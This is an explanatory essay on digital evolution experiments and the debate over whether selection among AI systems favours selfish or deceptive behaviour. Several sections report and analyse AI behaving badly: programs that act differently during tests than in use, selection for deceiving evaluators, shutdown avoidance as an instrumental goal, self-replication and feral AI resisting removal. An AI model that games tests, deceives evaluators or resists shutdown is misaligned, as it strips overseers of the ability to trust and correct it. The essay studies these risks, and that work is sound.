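Miles is right that nothing guarantees selection will keep favouring greater intelligence, but his explanation is wrong. In twentieth-century Iceland, selection favoured alleles that made people slightly more likely to leave school early and have a child by age 21.

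## Can self-replication produce problem-solving in a computer?

Human evolution happened once, and nobody can rerun it under different pressures, but researchers can rerun the evolution of computer programs that copy themselves. They can start hundreds of populations from the same point, record every ancestor and choose what helps a program leave more copies.

### How can a program evolve?

A program is a list of instructions in a computer's memory, which a processor carries out one at a time. Some instructions read and write memory, so a program can copy itself by reading each of its instructions in turn and writing it to another part of memory. If the copying sometimes goes wrong, the copies will vary and will pass most of their differences on to their own copies. If memory is limited, new programs have to overwrite old ones, and those that copy themselves faster become more common. All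 three of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection then hold.

The ecologist Thomas Ray built the first well-known system of this kind, Tierra, around 1990. He wrote its first self-copying program by hand, in 80 instructions. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes how that program's descendants competed for memory and processor time, and how some became parasites. One kind of parasite, only 45 instructions long, had lost its copying instructions and used those of a longer neighbour.

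Ray gave the programs no task except surviving and copying themselves, and many became simpler. He eventually found programs of 22 instructions that could copy themselves without help. Shorter programs take less time to copy, so selection favours them unless extra instructions bring an advantage. In an experiment published in 1967, Spiegelman's RNA likewise lost 83% of its length over 74 transfers to fresh test tubes, because the enzyme copied shorter molecules faster.

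In *Digital Evolution*, a 2003 magazine feature, the physicist Christoph Adami called Tierra a "proof of concept" but said he wanted a system he could experiment on, as biologists do with bacteria. In 1993 he, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, their main addition was to give extra processor time to programs that performed calculations, such as adding two numbers. The extra time meant these programs could copy themselves faster.

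### Can selection build a complex function?

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) reports the best-known experiment with Avida. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program that could copy itself but do nothing else. The program had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. About one copying error occurred for every four or five copies, and each new program replaced an existing one. Each run lasted nearly 16,000 generations, measured at the speed the first program copied itself.

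Programs could speed themselves up by performing any of nine logical functions on strings of 32 zeros and ones. The only logical instruction was *nand*, which gives 0 where both strings have a 1, and 1 everywhere else. A program had to build the other functions by combining *nand* with instructions that move data. The hardest function, EQU, gives 1 wherever the two strings match. For the short strings 1100 and 1010, *nand* gives 0111 and EQU gives 1001.

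EQU takes at least five *nand* operations, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. Performing EQU made a program run 32 times as fast, while the simplest functions doubled its speed.

| Functions that increased speed | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the other eight | 360 | 124 (34%) |
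| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed because selection did not preserve the simpler functions from which other populations built EQU. They produced more distinct programs than those in the first row, an average of 21.5 million against 12.2 million. No particular simple function was essential, since each one was missing from at least one program whose offspring was the first in its population to perform EQU.

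Lenski and colleagues followed one successful population in detail. The first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions to do so, and 22 of those also served simpler functions. That program differed from its parent by a single mutation. The previous mutation had more than halved the parent's fitness, yet when the researchers reversed it, the program could no longer perform EQU.

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, a partial solution was valuable only because the organisms could learn, whereas Avida rewarded simpler functions directly. Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that these rewards stacked the deck, and replied that Darwin's theory requires useful intermediate stages. This is a good answer to doubts that selection can build something complicated, but the programs evolved logic because the researchers had made logic speed up copying.

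Rewards of this kind can also become more demanding as the programs evolve. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* reports that Avida programs evolved more complex functions when parasites were present. A parasite infected a host by performing a function that the host used to obtain resources, and then took some of the host's processor time. Hosts could escape by relying on functions that the parasites could not perform. This resembles the arms race that Humphrey suggested for primates, although the hosts did not need to predict what a rival would do.

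### Can replication start by itself?

Ray and Adami's group each started with a human-written replicator. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started with random bytes instead. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and in their main programming language ten of these values are instructions. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each. In every round they paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result and split it in two. Programs could overwrite themselves and their partners, but nothing rewarded them for doing so.

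In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. One such program copied itself backwards, which worked because its instructions read the same in both directions. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation. Takeovers were very rare in the first 128 rounds, so few replicators can have been present at the start. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

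Some of the same researchers later qualified this conclusion. In 2024 they could detect replicators only after the replicators had taken over the soup. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a test that detects a single replicator, and compared running the soup with generating programs at random.

| How the programs arose | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
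| Interaction in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Every byte chosen at random | 29,000,000 |
| Half the bytes chosen to be instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the number 64 also made common | 94,000 |

The number 64 helps because it is the distance between the start of one program and the start of its partner. Replicators therefore arose in the soup faster than under completely random sampling, but much more slowly than under sampling by someone who knew which bytes were useful. Interaction was still necessary for a replicator to spread, but Knierim and colleagues no longer regard interaction as an unusually powerful way of finding one.

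Replication also does not start easily in every language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw it arise in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, in which the shortest replicator they could write was 60 bytes long. In a version of Forth, a single byte could copy itself, and replicators appeared in almost every run. A replicator can therefore be extremely simple, and most of those in these soups did nothing useful besides copy themselves.

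### Do replication and problem-solving evolve together?

In a Google study from July, *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added arithmetic problems to the soup. They began with 524,288 random 32-byte programs in machine code for the Z80, a 1970s processor. They divided the programs among 32 grids, or niches, and gave each niche a formula to calculate, such as 2n, n² + n or n³ + n² + n. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so programs had to multiply by repeated addition.

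Before a program could interact with a partner, the researchers tested it on three inputs. A program that failed interacted 30% of the time. One that passed could interact up to 100% of the time, minus a penalty for the number of steps it took. With the usual penalty, a program that passed in 100 steps would interact 94% of the time, and one that used all 512 permitted steps would interact 70% of the time. Passing only gave a program more opportunities to copy itself, if it was able to.

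In the experiments, self-replication and problem-solving both evolved from random bytes, often in the same programs. A program that solved its problem but could not copy itself was eventually overwritten by one that could.

The second was that the problems affected how programs copied themselves. The first replicators to spread used all 32 bytes for copying, so the number of niches with a solution fell. Later replicators needed only about four bytes because they used a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. They also took over when there were no problems to solve, because mutations were less likely to break them, but more slowly. When the researchers disabled the block-copying instruction, programs evolved a loop that copied one byte at a time. Without problems to solve, this loop failed to take over even in ten million rounds.

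Third, when the researchers increased the penalty for slow calculation, programs evolved to stop as soon as they had an answer. In a minority of runs, some programs stopped early during the test but kept running during interactions with other programs, which gave them time to copy themselves. They distinguished the two situations by checking the place where the test put its input, which was always zero during an interaction.

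The fourth finding was that programs needed solutions to easier problems to solve harder ones. When niches exchanged no programs, no program solved anything harder than a linear formula such as 2n. Neither giving the entire population of 524,288 a single problem nor giving credit for nearly correct answers helped much. But when 5% of pairings were with a program from anywhere in the population, solutions to easy formulas spread to other niches and became the starting point for solving harder ones. Lenski and colleagues had found much the same with EQU.

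Cicala and colleagues also tested whether having to copy themselves helped the programs. In a comparison system, the computer did the copying, so programs could use all 32 bytes for their calculations.

| Type of formula | Runs that solved it when programs copied themselves | Runs that solved it when the computer copied them |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (n²) | about 50–60% | over 96% |
| Cubic (n³) | 4–7% | 21–31% |

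Having to copy themselves made the programs worse at solving problems. They reached solutions by more varied routes, but were no more successful as a result. The comparison system, in which programs did not have to copy themselves, still relied on selection because programs that passed the test left more copies. Selection can therefore improve problem-solving even if the problem-solver cannot reproduce itself, as with a farm animal that breeds only by artificial insemination.

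### What happens when computing costs energy?

Brains use energy that an animal could otherwise use to reproduce. *Tapes Together Strong*, a September 2026 study by Jha, Cicala and colleagues, gave programs a similar trade-off. Each of 16,384 random programs received 24 units of energy per round and used one unit for every instruction it ran, whether to calculate, copy itself or interact with its partner. In each pair, the program with more energy also ran faster.

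One instruction took energy from the partner but wasted a fifth of it. The table shows how much energy a program gains in a round if copying uses 11 units and a theft takes 16.

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | 13 | −3 |
| Program steals | 25.8 | 9.8 |

A program always does better by stealing, but two programs that steal from each other end up with less than two that don't. Theft still stayed rare in the main experiments, including those that paired programs at random. Jha and colleagues explain that when neither program in a pair steals, both build up reserves, run faster in later rounds and can overwrite a stealing program before it finishes copying itself.

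This explanation is incomplete. In another experiment, which made stealing easier to evolve, about a fifth of programs were thieves on average, and this proportion hardly depended on how much energy theft wasted. "Cooperation" also has a narrow meaning here, since even the programs that did not steal reproduced by erasing their partners.

The result most relevant to intelligence came from an experiment in which programs could gain energy by doing sums. They evolved to do sums when little energy was available without them, and did fewer as more became available. This fits the earlier experiments, in which programs evolved to calculate when it helped them reproduce.

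The two sums, adding a fixed number to an input and adding a program's input to its partner's, were very easy. The formulas in the July study were harder, but a program only had to be right for whole numbers from 0 to 15, and its answers wrapped round to zero after 255. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* describes an Avida program that evolved a way to measure how far it had travelled, which is closer to animal behaviour. But each of these abilities solves one kind of problem. None of the programs could work out how to solve an unfamiliar problem, so they lacked intelligence in the sense of flexible problem-solving.

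### How do today's AI systems learn?

Today's strongest AI systems get their abilities mainly from gradient descent, which does not require them to reproduce. A large language model is a neural network whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the network predicts the next word, or part of a word, in a piece of text. The training software measures the error, or loss (L), calculates how a small change in each weight would affect it, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

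new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here w is a weight, ∂L/∂w is how quickly the loss rises as that weight increases, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and should turn 2 into 6. If the weight is 1, the output is 2 and the squared-error loss is 16. The slope is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. With η = 0.05, the weight rises to 1.8, the output rises to 3.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. Repeating this step brings the weight close to 3. Developers later train the model on tasks such as mathematics and programming, adjusting the weights to make high-reward answers more likely.

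Gradient descent calculates a useful direction to change every weight at once, whereas a mutation is random, and selection can act on it only through the number of copies that result. Gradient descent would not work on the Z80 programs, because changing one byte replaces an instruction with an unrelated one, so there is no gradient to follow.

Lo and Zhao describe what such systems can do when many of them work together. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The company said that about 10,000 AI agents reached the solution in 88 hours, then spent another 17 hours rewriting it so that proof-checking software could verify it. This is OpenAI's own account, but the problem is much harder than calculating n³.

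Lo and Zhao point out that the agents' search resembled evolution, because they tried variations and built on the promising ones. They were selecting ideas, however, and did not have to copy themselves to do it. (Whether AI agents are themselves under natural selection is a separate question.)

### Is reproduction necessary or sufficient for intelligence?

Reproduction is clearly not sufficient for problem-solving. Selection shortened the programs in Tierra, and the replicators in the original soup spread by copying themselves without solving any other problem. Even a large reward for a complex ability may not produce it if nothing rewards the steps towards it, as happened in the 50 populations that never evolved EQU.

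An intelligent system does not have to reproduce either, if the mathematical work of trained AI systems counts as intelligence. It would not count under Daeyeol Lee's definition, which ties intelligence to self-replication.

It is harder to say whether intelligence could exist if nothing had ever reproduced. Language models can learn to solve problems without reproducing, but they learn from text written by people, and people designed both the models and the training. Human brains evolved through reproduction, so these models do not show that intelligence could arise in a world without reproduction.

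### Does our existence show that intelligence evolves easily?

Some people have argued that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to do the same before long. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom objected that this argument ignores an observation selection effect, since people can only ask how intelligence evolved on a planet where it did evolve.

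Suppose there are very many planets like Earth, and intelligent life might evolve on one in ten of them or on one in a trillion. Either way, everyone who looks at their own planet's history will find that intelligent life evolved there. We therefore can't infer which case is true just from the fact that it evolved on Earth. Some philosophers disagree, because they think our existence favours whichever hypothesis implies more observers, so we should lean towards one in ten.

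The selection effect is less of a problem for evidence from other animals. Crows and octopuses solve problems well, and the last common ancestor of crows, octopuses and humans had at most a very simple nervous system. People could have existed without clever crows, so the selection effect does not explain why crows are clever. This suggests that good problem-solvers can evolve from such an ancestor without extraordinary luck. But the ancestor itself may have been very unlikely to appear, and the later change from animal intelligence to ours may have been very unlikely too.

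The experiments with programs avoid the selection effect because researchers can see the failures. Lenski and colleagues could count the 27 populations that did not evolve EQU as well as the 23 that did. But nobody knows how to use the success rate for EQU to estimate how often brains would evolve.

Even if intelligence evolves fairly easily on planets like Earth, repeating that evolution on a computer might take too much computing power. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI* reports Shulman and Bostrom's estimate that matching all the computation in the evolution of intelligence would take more than a century of Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. A century of doubling at that rate would multiply the number of transistors by about 10¹⁵. Language model developers did not need to repeat that evolution, partly because they could train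 their systems on what evolved minds had already written.

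## Are AI systems under natural selection, and would it make them selfish?

AI systems trained by gradient descent do not need to copy themselves, but people decide which finished systems to copy, modify or abandon. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that these decisions amount to natural selection, and that competition will make it favour systems that behave selfishly towards people.

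### Why might selection favour selfish AI?

Hendrycks's argument has five steps:

1. Many different AI systems will exist, because companies, armies and individuals want them for different purposes.
2. New systems will resemble earlier ones, because developers modify existing models, reuse designs and data that worked, and imitate their rivals.
3. Some systems will spread more than others.
4. Competition will weaken people's control over which traits spread. A company that checks every decision its AI makes will lose business to one that does not.
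5. Selection usually favours selfishness, and the conditions that let altruism evolve are unlikely to hold between people and much more intelligent machines.

The first three steps are Lewontin's conditions. Hendrycks concludes from all five that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. By this he means that they will tend to spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Dawkins had similarly defined selfishness by its effects.

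Suppose one company forbids its AI agent to break the law, while another only forbids its agent to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also commit profitable crimes that nobody will notice. It will tend to earn more, so other companies will copy it. An AI system that a business can't easily do without will also stay in use longer, and neither system has to want to survive for this to happen.

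The first three steps are easy to accept, but they are also true of harmless products, including web browsers, Hendrycks's own example. Chrome spread because people liked features such as tabbed browsing, while Internet Explorer lost users because it was slow and insecure. Browsers have descended from one another for decades without becoming aggressive, so the argument depends on the last two steps.

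His definition of selfishness also makes the conclusion less alarming than it sounds. He says an AI system that takes over somebody's job is often behaving selfishly. A mechanical loom was selfish in that sense too, but that does not imply it would resist being switched off.

### Is AI evolving like a wild animal or a dog?

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this makes them likely to be selfish. They borrow Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects.

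| | Typical animal evolution | AI development so far |
|---|---|---|
| Changes between generations | Mostly small | Often large redesigns |
| Source of new variants | Random mutation and recombination | Mostly deliberate changes |
| Inheritance | From parents | From any system that developers can copy or imitate |
| What decides which variants spread | The natural environment | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |

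The last row matters most to their argument. Under blind selection, the criteria arise from the environment and nobody controls reproduction. Under breeder selection, as in the experiments on fruit flies and guppies, humans choose the criteria and control reproduction. Both kinds meet Lewontin's conditions, but they can produce opposite results. People have bred many kinds of dog to be gentle and obedient. They often kill a dog that attacks someone or prevent it from breeding, so aggression towards people reduces a dog's fitness.

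Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts with a definition of natural selection broad enough to include dog breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. This is the best objection to his argument, and it also applies to talk of selfish genes. Saying that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate breeders by giving it floppy ears adds nothing to the observation that people like floppy ears.

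On this view, AI systems are currently under breeder selection. OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5. GPT-4 did not produce it by copying itself with small changes and competing with other models. If developers reject systems that deceive people or seek power, those traits will reduce a system's chances of having successors.

Boudry and Friederich claim only that the outcome of domesticating AI depends on what the breeders want, not that domesticated AI would be safe. People have also bred fighting dogs, and an army might select AI systems for their ability to kill.

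They also deny that market competition must make technology more dangerous. Flying became safer while airlines competed, partly because passengers avoid airlines that seem unsafe. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although some early critics had expected competition to erode its safety standards.

These cases show that competition and safety can go together. But passengers have a strong reason to pay for safety because they are on the plane. People may benefit when their AI agents cheat others, so customers will not always demand the safer product.

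Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to control than aircraft because it has so many uses and nobody fully understands how trained networks work, but they reply that farmers bred plants for centuries without understanding genetics. However, some of those farmers ended up with poisonous potatoes, which shows that controlling reproduction doesn't guarantee the intended result.

### What is evolvable AI?

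In April 2026, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published *Evolvable AI*, a warning from two biologists and an AI researcher. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry define evolvable AI as AI systems whose components, learning rules or conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They separate "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry and Friederich draw nearly the same distinction.

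Müller and colleagues think AI could become dangerous well before it matches human intelligence, once it is complex enough to keep evolving greater complexity. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), a magazine version of his reply, Boudry agrees that the debate focuses too much on human-level intelligence. Viruses, for example, evolve to evade our defences without any intelligence.

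Evolvable AI could also change faster than any virus. HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, explains that such systems could pass on what they had learned and improve by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares them to bacteria that acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria. An AI system might similarly identify an ability it lacked and find code that provided it.

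Boudry and Friederich treated such borrowing between lineages as a reason to call AI evolution less Darwinian. That may be right, but it is not reassuring, since bacteria that get a resistance gene from another species are no less dangerous than bacteria that inherit one.

Müller and colleagues say that some current research is moving towards an ecosystem scenario. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of AI coding agents. It selects an agent, uses a language model to write a modified version, tests that version and adds it to the archive if it is promising. The changes can improve the agents' ability to modify themselves.

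Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that humans chose the tests, which involve fixing bugs and doing programming exercises. The agents that do well have more descendants, but none copies itself outside the experiment. He is right that this is breeder selection. In Tierra, by contrast, programs copied themselves and nobody set them any other task.

### Do many breeders add up to blind selection?

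Müller and colleagues object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. They write that the spread of published models looks more like ecology than husbandry, because anybody can copy and modify a model once a company publishes its weights, and users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread.

Boudry answers that breeding by many people without a central plan is still breeding. Medieval farmers, for example, produced crop varieties and dog breeds through thousands of separate decisions. He adds that because people want different things, their choices are less likely to produce a single selfish type of AI.

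This reply works for traits on which people's preferences differ, such as whether an AI jokes or keeps its answers brief. But a few traits would help a system spread under almost any breeder, such as seeming more useful than it is or being hard to stop using. Having more breeders does not protect people against those traits if all the breeders mistakenly select for them.

Müller and colleagues also point out that selection continues after a developer releases a system. The developer may select for obedience, while the websites that use its models select for whatever keeps people's attention or gets past content filters.

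Testing AI systems before release is not enough if later selection strongly favours what the tests were meant to remove. Suppose a company creates 100 versions of a chatbot, of which 20 are manipulative. Its tests catch 18 of these, so it releases two manipulative versions and 80 honest ones, all with the same number of users. If use of the manipulative versions grows by 30% a month while use of the others stays constant, the manipulative versions will account for 37% of all use after a year and 74% after 18 months. But if the company also withdraws a quarter of the remaining manipulative chatbots each month, their use will be multiplied by 1.3 × 0.75 = 0.975 each month, so it will slowly shrink.

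Boudry accepts that this could cause harm but denies that it would be blind evolution. He compares engaging AI systems to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. The harm comes from people who want to make money, not from any selfishness in cigarettes.

But often nobody intends the result. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention Darwin's distinction between methodical selection, in which breeders aim for a particular trait, and unconscious selection, in which they change a breed just by keeping the individuals they like. A user may keep returning to a chatbot because it flatters them, and its developer may keep the version that attracts the most returning users. Flattery then spreads even though neither of them decided to make chatbots more flattering.

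This case falls between breeder selection and blind selection, because people control the copying but have not chosen the trait. Boudry is right that the chatbot has not gone feral, but, as Müller and colleagues point out, controlling the copying does not ensure that people get what they want.

### Does selecting for ability erode control?

Müller and colleagues think domestication is a poor comparison for another reason. Farmers mostly select animals and plants for traits such as higher milk yield or larger seeds, which do not make them harder to control. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and people can control other species because their own cognitive ability is superior.

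Boudry offers chess programs as a counterexample. Developers have made them far better than any human player, yet they are as easy to switch off as ever. He says a desire to survive or dominate must come either from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

The chess example shows that ability and obedience can increase together. But a chess program is good only at chess, which does not help it escape. An AI agent that can write software, find security flaws and persuade people could use those abilities to avoid control if it ever acted against its owners. Selection for general ability therefore removes a safeguard, as Müller and colleagues argue, but it does not by itself give an AI a motive to act against them, as Boudry argues.

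But Boudry's list of possible motives is incomplete. An AI system might pursue survival as an instrumental goal, for example by avoiding shutdown to finish a task, even if selection had never favoured survival.

In July 2026 PNAS published Boudry's letter *Domesticated, not feral: Why evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat*. In a reply published with it, Müller and colleagues called the threat too grave to leave to intuition. Their concern is a good reason to look for evidence, but it does not support either side's account of what selection would do.

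### When would selection favour deception?

In Harris's mathematical model, AI systems design their own successors, and a system's fitness is the amount of computing power people decide to give its successors.

Immediate fitness does not determine who wins in the long run, because a successful system may design poor successors. Harris therefore defines a lineage exponent, which measures how quickly a system's whole line of descendants grows:

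g = lim (F₀ × F₁ × … × Fₜ₋₁)^(1/t) as t → ∞

Here F₀ is the system's own fitness, and F₁, F₂ and so on are the average fitnesses of its descendants in later generations. The exponent is the long-run geometric mean of these averages, when the limit exists.

Suppose programs A and B each start with one unit of computing power. A has fitness 3, but all its descendants have fitness 1. B has fitness 1, but all its descendants have fitness 2.

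| Generation | A's line | B's line | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| 5 | 3 | 16 | 16% |
| 10 | 3 | 512 | 0.6% |

A's lineage exponent is 1 and B's is 2, so B's line takes over despite its bad start. Anyone who judged the two programs only by their own fitness would have expected A's line to take over.

Average fitness need not increase either. Suppose there is only one program, and it designs a successor with half its fitness, which then does the same. Fitness falls towards zero, and selection cannot prevent this because there are no competing programs. In the Price equation, the covariance term is zero and the transmission term is always negative. The decline could be rapid because an AI system could design a successor quite unlike itself, whereas a random mutation usually changes an animal's DNA only slightly.

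Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy, which keeps the same fitness and only copies itself. Locked copies preserve the best designs found so far. A weaker condition, in which each program has a chance η of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, guarantees only that the long-run geometric mean is at least η times the maximum.

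High fitness is good for people only if fitness measures what they want. Harris considers a case in which fitness is the sum of a program's real capability and its success at deceiving its human evaluators. If the two evolve independently and locked copies preserve the best of each, the population will approach the maximum of both capability and deception.

For example, suppose that capability can add up to 5 to a program's fitness and deception up to 2. An honest program with full capability has fitness 5, while a less capable one that gets 4 from capability and 2 from deception has fitness 6. If both copy themselves exactly and start equally common, the deceptive program will outnumber the honest one by about 38 to 1 after 20 generations. A program that was both fully capable and fully deceptive would be even more successful, with fitness 7.

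Boudry and Friederich had considered a scenario in which an AI hides its selfish motives from the people selecting it. They objected that this reasoning is circular, since the AI must already be selfish to want to hide anything. But deception in Harris's model can begin without a motive, as any accidental difference that makes a system look better than it is.

Barnyard grass, a weed of rice fields, evolved in much this way. Farmers pulled up the plants they recognised as weeds, so the ones that looked most like rice survived. The farmers chose which plants to remove, and the grass had no motives, but the weeding still produced a deceptive plant.

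Harris's result depends on the assumption that deception always increases fitness. Boudry argues that in practice it reduces fitness, because AI companies retrain models they catch deceiving people. Suppose deception adds 2 to fitness when evaluators miss it but subtracts 5 when they notice it. Deception then increases average fitness only if evaluators notice it less than two sevenths of the time, or about 29%. Better detection can therefore make selection act against deception. But evaluators who miss some deception will favour the kinds they find hardest to notice.

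Boudry also suggests that current language models appear deceptive only because they continue stories in which deception would make sense. Even if that is true, it makes little difference to selection, because a model that misleads an evaluator passes the test whatever the reason. He cites models' rising scores on alignment tests, which check whether they behave as people intend, as evidence that domestication is working. But scores would also rise if models had only become better at passing the tests.

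Harris recommends using objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined task, instead of human judgement to decide which systems reproduce. This would remove the pressure to deceive human judges, although systems could still evolve to score well without doing what people want. His model also leaves out much that could matter, including communication between AI systems and the merging of code from different lines. Even if nearly every system had the highest possible fitness, the harm from a single rare but catastrophic system could outweigh the benefits of all the rest.

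### What happened when AI agents evolved in a market?

Most of this debate has been theoretical, but in October 2026 Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues reported an experiment in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They created populations of 20 LLM agents, which are large language models that can use tools. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the written instructions each agent receives before its task.

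In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they produced.

When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and the researchers replaced it. They chose one of the five most profitable agents at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt with some variation. They told neither the agents nor the model rewriting the prompts how the market worked. The agents had no memory and received no feedback, so they could not plan or learn how to make money.

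A third version had no market. In each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. This neutral control shows what rewriting does without selection. The researchers ran each version ten times.

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
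| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy fell in the second market even though that market neither rewarded nor punished it. The model needs to write out its working to do hard arithmetic, and this uses tokens. At first, an average agent in that market earned 100 units a round and spent 309, so it would go bankrupt in round five. An agent that used 160 tokens would last until round 17. Prompts that discouraged written working therefore spread, including one that read "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

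Accuracy and token use were strongly correlated in all three versions, with an overall correlation of 0.82 across agents. Selection on one trait therefore changed the other, just as breeders who selected guppies for larger brains also produced fish with smaller guts.

Selection may not explain all of the rise to 94%, because accuracy also rose to 67% in the control, which had no selection. The control's rise was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, but it suggests that the model tends to write more careful prompts when asked for variation. The accuracy market still finished significantly above the control. The control replaced two agents a round, compared with an average of 0.74 in the accuracy market, so rewriting had more opportunity to change the control's prompts.

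The evidence for the fall in accuracy is stronger, because rewriting alone seems to raise accuracy. But the market was very unrealistic. Few customers would keep paying for answers that were wrong 90% of the time if they could check them. Pilgrim and colleagues reply that in many fields people cannot check an AI system's work, or do not bother to.

The researchers set the rules and controlled all copying, so this was breeder selection, and Boudry could fairly say that nothing went feral. But the experiment weakens his case for finding domestication reassuring, because the selected agents became useless even though nobody wanted them to.

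### Could evolving AI be dangerous without being selfish?

The philosophers Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao think so. Their article *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous* appeared in *Philosophy of Science* in 2026. The silent calculators support its title's claim. Pilgrim and colleagues say these agents resemble selfish ones in Hendrycks's sense, because they kept their costs low while giving customers bad answers. But the agents did not pursue their own survival, and their mistakes could still be dangerous in a hospital.

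If Ramsey and Tao are right, Boudry and Friederich's reply to Hendrycks is good but incomplete. It shows that breeder selection need not favour selfishness, but not that it will favour what people want.

James Miles, who thinks human intelligence has reached a natural limit, warns instead that AI built on biological models would lack compassion. This might be true of programs that evolved under blind selection. The relatedness between a program and a person would be zero, so Hamilton's rule would not favour any sacrifice by the program, however much the person benefited. Selection could still favour programs that helped people who helped them in return, but that would not protect people who had nothing to offer. Hendrycks similarly argues that kinship and reciprocity are unlikely to restrain AI systems that are superior to us in every way.

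However, the warning is wrong as a general claim about biology. Selection produced compassion in people, and breeders produced dogs that are friendly even to strangers. The warning is also wrong if "biological models" includes artificial neural networks, which are loosely based on brains. A network that developers train on human writing and then reward for helpful answers can respond kindly to someone in distress without any evolutionary reason to do so, whether or not it feels compassion.

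### What if AI systems went feral?

Both sides agree that blind selection among AI systems would be dangerous. Boudry even thinks some systems will probably escape human control eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them. To evolve, those systems would also have to copy themselves with heritable differences. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models could do many of the separate tasks involved in copying themselves to other computers, but still struggled with some.

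Müller and colleagues warn that attempts to remove evolving systems could leave survivors that are harder to remove, as antibiotics do with bacteria. Suppose a million copies of a program are spreading, and 100 of them are resistant. Each clean-up removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half the resistant ones.

| | Ordinary copies | Resistant copies | Resistant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 999,900 | 100 | 0.01% |
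| After one clean-up | 9,999 | 50 | 0.5% |
| After two | 100 | 25 | 20% |
| After three | 1 | 12 or 13 | about 93% |

The share of resistant copies rises quickly, but the total number of copies falls from a million to about 14. Defenders who act again before the survivors multiply could still remove them all. If the defenders stop too early, nearly all the new copies will be resistant.

Boudry expects a long arms race instead of a catastrophe, because computer viruses have spread for decades without destroying civilisation and defenders could use obedient AI systems to hunt the feral ones. But he and Friederich note that most computer viruses copy themselves without variation, so their history is weak evidence about programs that evolve. Some viruses do alter their own code, although usually in ways their programmers planned.

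He also points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely eat all their prey. This is only partly reassuring, because parasites and predators need the species they exploit. A feral AI might compete with people for electricity and computers without needing people, and species that compete for resources do sometimes eliminate each other. Boudry acknowledges that humans probably drove many large animals to extinction, but replies that those animals had no equivalent of the obedient AI systems that would help us.

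According to HUN-REN, Müller and colleagues want humans to keep "absolute and complete" central control over the reproduction of AI systems. By their own argument, this would be difficult, since nobody can reliably recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights. Boudry agrees that governments should probably ban AI agents that copy themselves in the wild. The two sides therefore disagree more about how close the danger is than about what to do.

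### Could humans and AI become one evolving unit?

Szathmáry fears that AI could replace or dominate people in a new major transition in evolution. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has explored the possibility that people and AI systems instead become parts of the same individual. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) argues that if the two come to depend on each other enough, selection could act on them as a single unit.

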